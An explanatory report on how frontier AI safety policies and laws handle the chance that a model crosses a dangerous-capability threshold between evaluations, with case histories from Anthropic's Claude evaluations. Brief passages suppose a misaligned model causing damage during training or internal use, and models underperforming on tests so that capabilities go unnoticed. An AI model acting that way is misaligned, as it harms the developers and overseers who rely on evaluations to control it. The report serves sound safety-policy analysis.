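# Estimating the probability that an AI model crosses a risk threshold between evaluations

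## What does a probability say that a pass or fail verdict does not?

A frontier safety policy is an AI developer's published rules for testing its most capable models and for the safeguards each level of capability requires. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first policy that September. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve developers had a policy by the end of 2025, and nine of the policies contained capability thresholds.

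A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability, set in advance, at which a developer must add stronger safeguards. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also describes compute thresholds, which are based on the computing power used in training, and risk thresholds, which cap the likelihood and size of the harm itself, as aviation regulators cap catastrophic failures per flight hour. Most developers have settled on capability as a compromise, because compute is easy to count but a poor guide to danger, while harm is what people care about but nobody can yet estimate it reliably for AI. The probability that a model has crossed a capability threshold therefore differs from the probability of an attack, since a model can be well over the threshold for a year without anyone with bad intentions using it.

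The most familiar risk threshold concerns help with biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets one threshold at the point where a model can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and deploy chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic calls this threshold CB-1, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind word comparable thresholds differently. For models that cross CB-1, Anthropic promises filters that screen conversations, controls on who may bypass the filters, and security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. A model crosses it if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

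Nobody can test CB-1 directly, so evaluators use dangerous-capability evaluations, which are indirect tests meant to show how close a model is to a threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports fairly typical results. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology planning tasks, where anything over 0.80 counted as notable. On virology questions with images it scored 0.58, against an expert average of 0.221. A third test asked for DNA designs that would get past the screening at DNA-synthesis companies. The model met every criterion for one pathogen out of ten, far below the level for even low concern. Anthropic doubts that this last test tracks real biological success and plans to drop it. From these results, the company concluded that the model "may cross" CB-1.

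Since tests are imperfect and come at intervals, developers have also relied on a safety buffer, which is a margin between the score that triggers action and the capability they believe to be dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain the reasoning in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. Evaluators look for easier "precursor" skills. If the model lacks them, evaluators assume that the dangerous skills are some way off and that the developer can keep scaling until the next test. This assumption holds only if the margin is larger than the growth in capability between tests, and the size of the margin is hard to know. Anthropic (2026) conceded in an October 2024 entry in its public log of policy changes that its tests in one domain were never designed to establish the sixfold scaling buffer in its policy, because its techniques could not support confident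 predictions of that sort.

### Three verdicts

Evaluators usually reduce the evidence to one of three verdicts: the model is below the threshold, it is above it, or they cannot rule out that it is above it.

A probability shows how confident evaluators are that a model falls below a risk threshold. A reader who sees only "does not cross" cannot tell whether the evaluators would have bet on it at twenty to one or at two to one. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2, all from mid-to-late 2026, the same verdict of below CB-2. But it called the Mythos 5 finding "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and the evidence for Mythos 5.1 was mixed. In a planning exercise about a crop disease, in which every team used the model, graders could not reliably tell the work of teams with plant-disease specialists from that of teams with general microbiologists. That is roughly what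 one would expect if the model were replacing scarce expertise. However, expert testers found few original ideas and poor strategic judgement in the model's work, and none rated its help as equal to a world-leading expert's. The testers also disagreed about how much it helped, with two chemists rating it about equal to a knowledgeable specialist and a third giving it zero out of four. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment, finds that most of the verdict rests on human-run exercises of this kind.

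In the Mythos 5.1 system card, "above" the CB-1 threshold means something like "quite possibly above, and handled as above to be safe". In the summary, Anthropic judges that the model "has CB-1 capabilities". A few pages later, the company finds it "difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes this threshold", and explains that it has "conservatively" treated earlier, weaker models as having crossed it. The verdict is uncertain because nobody completes the task that CB-1 describes. If a model had completed it, "above" would be the firmest of the verdicts, because the model would have shown that it can do the task.

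An evaluation can also conclude that a risk "cannot be ruled out". When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its stricter AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, but stated in *Activating ASL3 protections* that it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. Anthropic has since described this as a precaution, taken because it "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic science degrees. That wording fits a probability of 5% about as well as one of 80%. Nine months after the launch, Anthropic (2026) introduced the third version of its policy and described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could not make a strong argument that risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to settle the matter, but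 more powerful models are released before such studies finish.

The developer applies its own safeguards either way, so the vagueness may matter less there than it does outside the company. Anthropic admits that its internal uncertainty makes a weak case for action by other developers and governments, and they can't tell how worried to be from a verdict that stays the same from 5% to 80%. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a 2026 post, proposes extra warning levels within the same grey area. More levels would narrow the range of probabilities that each verdict covers, but each level would still end in a yes or no with no stated confidence.

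None of these verdicts includes a date, either. Anthropic placed Claude Sonnet 3.7 below the threshold, but added that there was a "very real possibility" that models in the near future would need the stricter safeguards. The next model, Opus 4, got them. The warning was apt but hard to plan around, because a regulator, or a security team deciding how many people to hire, could have read "very real possibility" as 15% or as 60%.

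A crossing probability, the probability that a capability exceeds a stated threshold at some time before the next scheduled evaluation, fills both gaps. Had the evaluators of the three Mythos models given, say, 4%, 12% and 30% for CB-2, the company would have seen the threshold getting closer even though the verdict did not change. A forecaster is calibrated when events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Checking calibration requires many forecasts, so a single crossing does not prove that a 20% forecast was wrong.

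A probability is a claim that somebody could later check, but it adds no new evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's newest system card, describes the threshold assessments as "a function of vibes", and a percentage based on the same impressions would be no better founded. Mowshowitz also makes two probability claims without figures. The first is that the chance that the latest small improvement put the model over CB-2 seems small, and the second is that Anthropic's method may well not catch the eventual step change in advance. Because the first claim is about the current model and the second is about a future one, an evaluator could be right about either while being badly wrong about the other.

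### Three ways over the line

In a *missed crossing*, the tested model was already above the threshold and the evaluators failed to see it. The usual cause is weak elicitation. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and computing budget that evaluators use to bring out what a model can do. According to Anthropic's log for 2024, some of its tests had lacked basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. Refusals can also lower scores. For much of its biology testing of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used a version that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, and even that version occasionally refused or underperformed.

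A model that was below the threshold with every method available on the day of the test can cross it later, with no change to its weights, if somebody finds a better way to elicit its capabilities. Barnett and Thiergart cite an example from computer security. In the original tests of a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a class of software flaws. Project Naptime later gave the same model new tools and working steps, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it could retry. Whether this counts as a missed crossing or a later one depends on what a skilled user could have built at the time of the original tests, and reasonable people will disagree about that. Mythos 5.1 might cross the CB-2 threshold in the same way. Anthropic found that better prompting and tools partly fixed the weaknesses that kept it below the threshold, although gaps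 in ideas and knowledge remained despite persistent effort.

In a *successor crossing*, a new model crosses the threshold before anyone has tested it. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways this can happen. The gap between precursor skills and dangerous ones may be narrower than the evaluators supposed, so that a model clears it between two scheduled tests. Or the dangerous skill may arrive together with its precursor, or without it, and then even testing more often gives no warning.

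A rule to test every model before release mostly deals with the risk that customers will misuse a successor that has crossed the threshold, but harm can also occur before release. Thieves can take the weights of an unreleased model, and Barnett and Thiergart point out that a misaligned model, one pursuing aims its makers did not intend, could do damage during training or while the developer's staff are using it. A crossing probability therefore has to cover all three events, because in each of them a model is above the threshold while people act as though it were below it.

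It helps to state the component probabilities as well as the total. A high probability that the current test missed a crossing is a reason to spend more on that test. If most of the probability comes from a successor model, the money would be better spent on testing that model earlier. The component probabilities can't simply be added, because if today's model has already crossed the threshold unnoticed, its successor very likely will too, and a sum would count the same risk twice.

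### What the question has to name

Two evaluators who give probabilities of 10% and 40% may have answered different questions without disagreeing. The questions usually differ in the model, the threshold, the date or the level of effort.

A forecasting question needs to specify which models it covers. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, but Fable has stricter filters in biology and computer security, so a customer could have access to a capability in Mythos that is blocked in Fable. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 also discussed two models that the company has no plans to release. A question about "Anthropic's released models" leaves these out, and with them a good part of the successor problem.

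The definition of a threshold can also change. Anthropic revised its definition of CB-2 in May 2026, so a forecast from April and one from June are about different thresholds with the same name. Some of the wording is now easier to forecast against. In the current version, Anthropic gives an example of a "well-resourced team" (millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes) and suggests that the "small number" of world-leading specialists might be in the hundreds. How test results map onto the definition is still unclear. Mowshowitz complains that the numbers go up with each model, but Anthropic has not made clear what higher number would have triggered CB-2. Without a clear mapping, two people can look at the same results next year and disagree about whether a model crossed the threshold.

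The date of the next test matters because a crossing is more likely over a longer period. When Anthropic lengthened its test interval from three months to six in October 2024, the probability of a crossing before the next test rose, even though no model had changed.

Effort is the part people most often leave out. A model may be harmless when an amateur spends an afternoon with it but dangerous when a laboratory has the budget to fine-tune it. The right level of effort to assume depends on the threat. Barnett and Thiergart argue that for misuse, evaluators need only consider the abilities human attackers could elicit, but for a model acting on its own, they would have to consider everything it can do, including abilities no tester has found.

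A usable question might be, "What is the probability that, by 31 March 2027, Anthropic will have trained at least one model, released or not, that a panel named today would judge to meet the CB-1 definition in version 3.4 of the policy, if science graduates used it with its safeguards removed and had three months and $50,000 of computing?" The wording is clumsy, and the panel might still split, but two evaluators who give different answers are at least disagreeing about the facts rather than about what the question means.

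### Two general measures

Dangerous-capability tests are expensive and change often, which makes it hard to fit a trend to their results. Forecasters therefore rely on two measures of general ability.

A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. To estimate it, researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, run the model on the same tasks, and fit a curve of its success rate against task length. A model with a four-hour horizon may need only ten minutes for a task that takes a skilled person four hours. It would fail half of such tasks, so a four-hour horizon does not mean that people can rely on it for them.

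A capabilities index combines many benchmarks into a single score. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI, which uses internal test results, so the two indexes' scores are not directly comparable. The AECI fixes Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model from June 2024, at 130. In September 2026, Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 at about 162 (95% interval 158 to 169) and Mythos 5 at about 159 (95% interval 156 to 165). Each new edition refits all the models together, which shifts old scores a little, so forecasters need to specify which edition will settle a forecast about the index.

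A steady index is easier to project than a mixed set of biology tests, but it is hard to infer a specific danger from a general score. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 on the index, yet the biologists who had tested both models for dangerous help rated the newer one equal or lower.

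## What do frontier safety policies ask evaluators to forecast?

From October 2024 to February 2026, Anthropic's policy required its evaluators to forecast how test results would change before the next full round of testing. This requirement was one item in a list and did not call for a numerical estimate, and Anthropic removed it when it rewrote the policy. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies mention forecasts or likelihoods but don't explain how to estimate them. The clearest current requirement is in a voluntary European code of practice, whose signatories must estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any they have today.

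### Anthropic's forecasting clause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold rise in effective compute and at least every three months. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, so doubling both the computing power and the efficiency of the training methods counts as a fourfold rise. The three-month limit was meant to catch gains from fine-tuning, prompting and tools.

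At this stage Anthropic relied on a safety buffer and had no forecasting rule. It intended its tests to give warning while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute short of danger. With a test at every fourfold increase, a model that only just passed would still be a factor of 1.5 short of danger at the next test. But this buffer works only if evaluators can tell where the sixfold point lies, and Anthropic's evaluators could not. In an October 2024 log entry, Anthropic called the danger minimal for now because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that in future "quantitative predictions may become necessary".

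Version 2, from October 2024, lengthened the testing interval from three months to six. Anthropic made this change because its latest round of tests had run three days late and it had found that the three-month schedule pushed its teams to test often at the expense of testing well. According to the change log in version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 2 also replaced the sixfold buffer with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect performance on the same tasks.

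Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) contains the full wording of the clause, and the company's change logs record no revision to it after version 2.0. Testing had two stages. In the first, a quick preliminary assessment, evaluators decided whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through full testing. A model met this description if automated tests in risky domains showed at least a fourfold gain in effective compute, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. Anthropic used calendar time for the second criterion because it had no way to measure the improvements directly. A model that met neither criterion needed no further tests, although the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, could still order them.

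A model that met either mark went on to a comprehensive assessment, which Anthropic aimed to finish within about a month. To keep the lighter safeguards, the company had to show that the model was unlikely to reach any threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". Evaluators had to map the ways the model could cause harm, provide strong evidence from tests that it lacked the necessary skills, and show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not elicit those skills. They also had to make "informal forecasts" of how likely further training and elicitation were to improve the test results before the next comprehensive assessment.

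Taken literally, that last question is too easy. Some improvement over six months is close to certain, and what matters is how much. Anthropic dealt with this in a footnote, number 7, which has two quantities for evaluators to estimate:

- the extent to which widely available elicitation techniques may improve
- the model's likely scores on the same tasks at the start of the next round

The first quantity covers a fixed model that becomes more dangerous because people learn to use it better, as happened with GPT-4 Turbo and Project Naptime. The second could cover a successor, but the wording is ambiguous. The footnote refers to "the model", while the clause it belongs to includes further training, and after six months an old model with further training may differ greatly from a new one. Neither quantity covers a threshold crossing that an evaluation missed.

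Evaluators who estimated both quantities well would still be unable to calculate the probability of a crossing. Suppose a model scores 0.60 on a virology planning task and the evaluators expect 0.75 in six months. They would also need to know how uncertain the 0.75 is and what score a model at the threshold would get, and the footnote doesn't cover either.

Anthropic called both quantities open research questions and aimed to improve the forecasts "so that they can be relied upon for risk judgments", which implies that nobody should rely on them yet. The assessment's design also gave the forecasts little weight. For the other three parts, Anthropic set a standard of proof, such as a "compelling case" or "strong evidence", and had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold if the evidence fell short. The fourth part only required evaluators to make a forecast, and any forecast met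 the requirement, even one that scores would double.

Other parts of version 2 relied more on judgements about the future. Evaluators had to leave a safety margin in case someone stole the model, or fine-tuned it through Anthropic's products, and pushed it over a threshold in the months after testing. Anthropic described such effects as very difficult to estimate. If a model came out barely below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were ready. That is a sensible response to a high probability of crossing, but the policy didn't require it or set a probability at which the officer should consider it.

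### What replaced the clause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the forecasting clause. Anthropic has since revised the policy four times, most recently in version 3.4, dated 8 July 2026, and has not restored the clause.

Anthropic also gave up its fixed triggers for testing. It now works to a schedule of Risk Reports instead, published every three to six months and covering its released models and some that it uses only internally. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company must also publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any it has analysed in public. Forecasters need a date for the next test to estimate the probability of a crossing, and the closest equivalent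 in the current policy is the due date of the next Risk Report. A report may describe the company's models as they stood up to 30 days before publication, so if no new model prompts an update, readers could be relying on seven-month-old information by the time the next report arrives.

Each Risk Report has to contain a part called "looking forward", where Anthropic only has to outline its plans for monitoring and mitigating the risks over time. A developer could carry out these plans without ever estimating what its next model will be able to do. In Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), the "looking forward" part of the chapter on misaligned models takes up about a page of more than sixty. Under limitations, the same chapter has a heading for the possibility that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

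The threshold for automated AI research still requires some forward-looking judgement. In version 3.0, a model met this threshold if Anthropic determined that it could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. In version 3.4, the threshold would be met if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the company were to "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving at double the previous rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the change and further acceleration likely to follow. Doubling is a demanding standard because progress compounds. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, Anthropic would look for about 81-fold growth, which is two normal years of growth in one.

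The words "or expect" mean that a forecast alone can put the company over this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that this happened in November 2026, when Anthropic declared the threshold met because of what it expected from future models. Five days before that declaration, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had judged it plausible that the company's July models were already over its early-warning threshold. The policy does not specify how confident Anthropic has to be in such an expectation or how far ahead it should look. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

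An appendix about competitors contains a second prediction. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), explains that up to version 2.2, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In version 3, the commitment to delay depends on what other companies are doing. For example, if Anthropic has developed or "will imminently develop" a model that meets the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it would delay as needed until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained.

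Here a forecast does lead to a binding action, at least on paper. But Anthropic has to predict both its own models and its rivals', and it needs "clear evidence" for the prediction. Developers keep their strongest unreleased models secret, so such evidence will be rare, and the more evenly matched the companies are, the less likely the commitment is to apply. In a second scenario, every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic would then have to match their overall level of risk reduction, and delay until it did. Anthropic can still pause in other circumstances, as it clarified in version 3.1, but it doesn't have to.

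### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The first edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2023) described the company's processes to "track, evaluate, forecast, and protect against" catastrophic risks. It required OpenAI to harden its security if it reached a "high" level of risk or forecast that it would. If OpenAI reached "critical" risk or forecast that it would, it had to have mitigations in place by the time its models got to that level. OpenAI also committed to running its tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, a much shorter interval than Anthropic's.

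The second edition of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets no fixed interval between evaluations, in either months or compute. OpenAI tests models during development and before the deployments that the framework covers. *High* capabilities significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before it releases a model with them. *Critical* capabilities create a new kind of threat and require safeguards during development. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has worked out what those safeguards are. The framework extends this caution to models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical, so a forecast can still trigger a duty.

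OpenAI does not specify who makes the forecast, what evidence they use, how far ahead they look, or at what probability a model counts as forecast to reach Critical. The framework also does not go into the details of the capability evaluations, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the second edition, points out.

The gap is a problem because a threshold that applies during development calls for a warning before the model exists. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI had run the tests over the previous few days and reached its conclusion the night before. The disclosure was prompt, but the model already existed. An estimate of the crossing probability made before the training run would have given security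 teams at OpenAI and elsewhere some months to prepare.

OpenAI provides for early warning in one area, AI self-improvement. A model can reach the Critical threshold there by meeting a leading indicator, which is being a superhuman research agent. The lagging indicator is a full generation of improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anyone who waited for the lagging indicator would learn several months late that the threshold had been crossed. The High threshold is an earlier milestone, equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI wants to have made significant progress on its safety and security investments by then. Such milestones help with preparation, but the company would still have to forecast the time between them.

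Each of Google DeepMind's early-warning evaluations has an alert threshold, which is a score below the danger level. A model that reaches this score may reach the capability threshold itself before evaluators next run the tests. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, the company aimed to test after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. By its 2025 revisions it had dropped these figures in favour of testing "regularly", but it kept the early-warning evaluations.

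An alert threshold of this kind reduces the probability of a crossing to a yes-or-no result. To set it, Google DeepMind has to judge how much a model could improve before the next test and how likely a crossing has to be before "may" applies. The framework gives no figure for either, so an alert could mean a 5% chance of crossing or a 50% one. Google DeepMind allows for testing more often or moving the alert threshold if faster progress makes its safety buffer inadequate. For models that might represent an exceptional jump, it also intends to assess the likelihood of dangerous capabilities before and during training "where appropriate".

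Under METR's template for a safety policy, evaluators estimate how much training compute a model would need to exceed a threshold. This is practical because a developer knows the size of its planned training runs much better than it knows when a capability will appear. If evaluators put a 20% chance on the threshold lying within the next threefold increase in compute, and the developer plans a run of that size for spring, the spring model has roughly a 20% chance of crossing the threshold. The estimate leaves out gains that need no extra training compute, such as those from better prompting and tools. It also becomes unreliable if better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with much less compute than the evaluators assumed.

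### The European code and California's law

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter applies to providers of the most capable models. A provider that signs must write a framework for managing severe risks, and will normally define risk tiers based on what models can do, including at least one that its models have not yet reached.

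For risks with such tiers, the provider must estimate when it reasonably foresees having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. The estimate may be a range of times or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys, aggregate forecasts and joint work with other providers. The provider must justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties.

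A reader can calculate much more from probabilities attached to dates than from a time range. Suppose a provider gives a 10% chance of crossing by the end of March and a 35% chance by the end of September. If the next evaluation is at the end of September, the probability of crossing before then is 35%. If March ends and the provider is sure that no model has crossed, the probability for the next six months is (35% − 10%) / (100% − 10%), or about 28%. A provider that writes "between six and eighteen months" gives no probability for September or any other date unless it also states how confident it is in the range.

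To answer the European question, a provider must also know the highest tier that a model has "already reached", which evaluators often can't establish. If its tests missed a crossing, the provider would estimate a future date for a crossing that has already happened.

The forecast doesn't determine when the next test happens either. Providers choose their own trigger points for lighter tests, which may depend on time, compute or stage of development. They carry out a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market, and update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. A six-month forecast would fit that schedule, but the code doesn't require providers to use that period.

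The public may never see the estimate, because the full framework goes to the Commission's AI Office and providers publish at most a summary. OpenAI (2026) released its summary in May 2026, alongside a Preparedness Framework that it still treats as the foundation of its approach. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. The tiers don't include a date or a probability for reaching the next one. OpenAI does estimate the probability of harm for these risks, which is different from the probability of reaching a tier.

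OpenAI makes some allowance for the future in other ways. It treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, and adds safety margins when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. It also promises to record the "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold", which could help a forecaster. If OpenAI wrote, for instance, that its safety argument would fail once the model could troubleshoot laboratory work unaided, an outsider could try to estimate when that would happen. But OpenAI can list these conditions without judging how likely each one is or how soon it might arise.

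California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) contains no comparable duty. Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish a framework describing how they define thresholds, assess whether models have dangerous capabilities and apply safeguards. They must review it at least once a year, report on each new frontier model they deploy, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These requirements all concern existing models, so a developer could comply fully without considering when its next model might cross a threshold.

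### Which forecasts bind a developer

None of the policies and laws in the table requires a crossing probability. The European code comes closest, since a signatory has to give at least a range of times.

| Policy or law | Timing of tests or reports | Forecast required | Form of the answer | Duty to act on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1 (2023) | Every fourfold rise in effective compute; every three months | None | None | None |
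| Anthropic, version 2 (2024–2026) | Every fourfold rise in effective compute; every six months | Change in test results before the next round | Informal; no number needed | None |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | Risk Report every three to six months | None as a routine; expectations count towards the automated-research threshold | Narrative | Conditional on competitors |
| OpenAI, second edition (2025) | During development and before covered deployments | Whether a model will reach Critical | Unspecified | Safeguards during development |
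| Google DeepMind (2025) | "Regularly" | Whether a model may cross before the next test | An alert score | Assess the risk and plan a response |
| EU code of practice (2025) | Provider's own trigger points; report updates at least every six months | When a model will exceed the highest tier reached so far | Time range or probability distribution, with reasons | No set trigger |
| California's SB 53 (2026) | Framework review every year | None | None | None |

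The policies are weakest in the last column. OpenAI has attached a duty to a forecast without defining the forecast, so the company can decide when the duty applies. The European code defines its estimate fairly well, but no estimate by itself obliges a provider to act, whether the provider expects to exceed its highest tier within a month or in three years. Under a separate measure, a provider that can reasonably foresee that its risks will soon be unacceptable must act to keep them acceptable before going further. An estimate of one month should count as evidence that the provider can foresee this, but the code has no rule connecting the estimate to the measure.

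Developers also have a legal reason to be cautious about what they promise. Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for failing to follow its own published framework. A company that put a forecasting duty in that framework could be fined for neglecting it, while a rival that promised less would avoid that risk. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework to meet the law and keeps its language about models "forecasted to reach" Critical in the separate Preparedness Framework. Anthropic likewise uses separate documents for legal requirements that differ from its own policy. The companies may have other reasons for this division, but it leaves their forecasting commitments mostly in voluntary documents that they can rewrite whenever they like, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

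## What happened when developers made such forecasts?

In 2024, Anthropic estimated the percentage chance that a model would cross its own warning scores, before its policy called for forecasts of any kind. Its later judgements about future capability came with fewer published numbers but had larger consequences, up to a declaration in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated AI research.

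### Claude 3 Opus, 2024

Anthropic tested Claude 3 Opus under the first version of its policy, when it still planned to test every three months. Evaluators checked whether the model could help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or with cyberattacks, and whether it could survive and spread online without human help ("autonomous replication and adaptation"). Anthropic had set warning scores for each danger, which it called yellow lines. If a model reached one, the company had to pause until it had safeguards ready or had built a harder test.

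Anthropic set the yellow lines cautiously, so that a model scoring below them would also be below the red lines, the capabilities that called for stronger safeguards. A model could pass a yellow line and still be below the red lines, and the policy's sixfold safety buffer separated the red lines from real danger.

Anthropic's evaluation report included a forecast alongside the scores. Anthropic's teams "informally estimated" the model's chances of passing each line with three more months of better elicitation and no further pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. They put the chance at roughly 30% for the autonomy line, 30% for at least one of the weapons lines and 5% for the cyber lines.

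Anthropic did not combine the three figures. If the events were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − (0.70 × 0.70 × 0.95), or about 53%. They probably weren't independent, since better prompting would help on several tests at once. If the events overlapped as much as possible, the chance would be 30%. Either way, the teams thought a model they had just tested had a substantial chance of reaching a warning score by the next round, without any new pretraining.

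The question was good in that it named a model, a kind of effort and a period that matched the interval between tests. Anthropic offered it as a rough measure of the elicitation gap, the difference between what a test brought out and what a skilled user could bring out with more effort or newer methods. But the teams excluded new pretraining, so their forecasts left out the chance that a larger successor would cross the threshold first. They also forecast test scores, so a reader who wanted the probability of real danger would have had to estimate how the scores related to it.

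The forecasts' weak point was the definition of the threshold. Anthropic warned in the report that it was still revising its threat models and yellow lines, so the exact thresholds would probably change. One contributor later explained that their own numbers included a lot of uncertainty about which yellow lines the company would develop for the next round, but thought other contributors might have had the current tests in mind, at least where those tests were more stable.

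That makes the 30% hard to interpret. If half the contributors put 10% on the existing weapons tests and the other half put 50% on whatever tests came next, the average would be 30%, even though nobody gave that answer to either question. The contributor also thought that people were reading more confidence into the 30% than it deserved, and said they had had enough calibration training to avoid very low probabilities. The 5% for cyberattacks may therefore partly reflect a habit of avoiding lower numbers.

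The estimates did not change the model's safeguards and were not intended to. According to the contributor, they were meant to guide research, and a high estimate was a reason to build harder tests or work on elicitation. When a reader asked what percentage would count as crossing the line, the contributor did not name one and thought it reasonable to continue more or less regardless of the forecast. The contributor expected Anthropic to rerun the tests early if a promising new elicitation technique appeared.

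Nobody could have judged with much confidence whether the forecast was right, because the contributors had not agreed on the tests that would settle it. When Anthropic added forecasting to its policy that October, it asked for "informal forecasts" of scores on the same tasks. Fixing the tasks kept the threshold from shifting, but the forecasts no longer included probabilities.

### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

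A year later, uncertainty about a threshold crossing did change Anthropic's actions. Anthropic could release a model with the lighter ASL-2 safeguards only if it found the model's capabilities "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Claude Opus 4 was the first model for which it could not make that finding. Deciding whether a model is sufficiently far away requires some view of how much closer the model, or an attacker working with it, could get before the next assessment.

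The Frontier Red Team, which runs the dangerous-capability tests, wrote a capability report, and a second internal team, Alignment Stress Testing, criticised it. After the company consulted outside experts on the results, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive made the decision.

The evaluators tested several snapshots of the model from different points in training, including versions without refusal training. Some did better on weapons tests and others on cyber or autonomy tests. Anthropic included every snapshot's scores in the final report, an approach it called conservative, so that the decision would reflect the best performance of any version. This is sensible when the aim is to avoid missing a danger, but it is less helpful for estimating a probability, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate what any one version can reliably do.

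Opus 4 did better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on tasks about acquiring viruses, and its behavior was more worrying when experts probed it for dangerous help. Several outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time, showed smaller gains and stayed under the lighter safeguards.

In 2025, Anthropic wrote that it "cannot rule out that further testing will show" a crossing of the weapons threshold. The teams had answered a similar question in 2024, as both concern what more work on a fixed model would reveal, and their answer for weapons was 30%. Anthropic gave no figure when it explained its 2025 decision, which it called "a precautionary, provisional action".

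Readers can infer from the decision that Anthropic thought Opus 4 was more likely than Sonnet 4 to have crossed the weapons threshold. They can also infer that Anthropic thought Opus 4 was more likely to need ASL-3, the level it received, than ASL-4, the next level up, which Anthropic said it had ruled out. But they can't tell how far apart these probabilities were, or how low one had to be for Anthropic to say "ruled out".

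Anthropic activated new filters and security measures without a numerical estimate, for a model that might not have needed them. Its policy put the burden of proof on showing that a model was safe, so doubt was enough to require the safeguards. This approach works well while the safeguards are ready and affordable. It is little help in deciding how much to spend on preparing the next level of safeguards, because that depends on how soon a model is likely to need them.

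### The staff surveys of 2026

Anthropic's policy in early 2026 set its threshold for automated research at a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that the model had saturated most of its automated tests in this area, scoring so highly that the tests could no longer show it was below the threshold.

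The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff instead. It asked them whether better scaffolding (the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and working steps) and better tooling could turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. None thought so. Like the 2024 question, this one covered a fixed model and three months of further work on elicitation, but respondents were predicting whether the model could replace a colleague, which no test measured.

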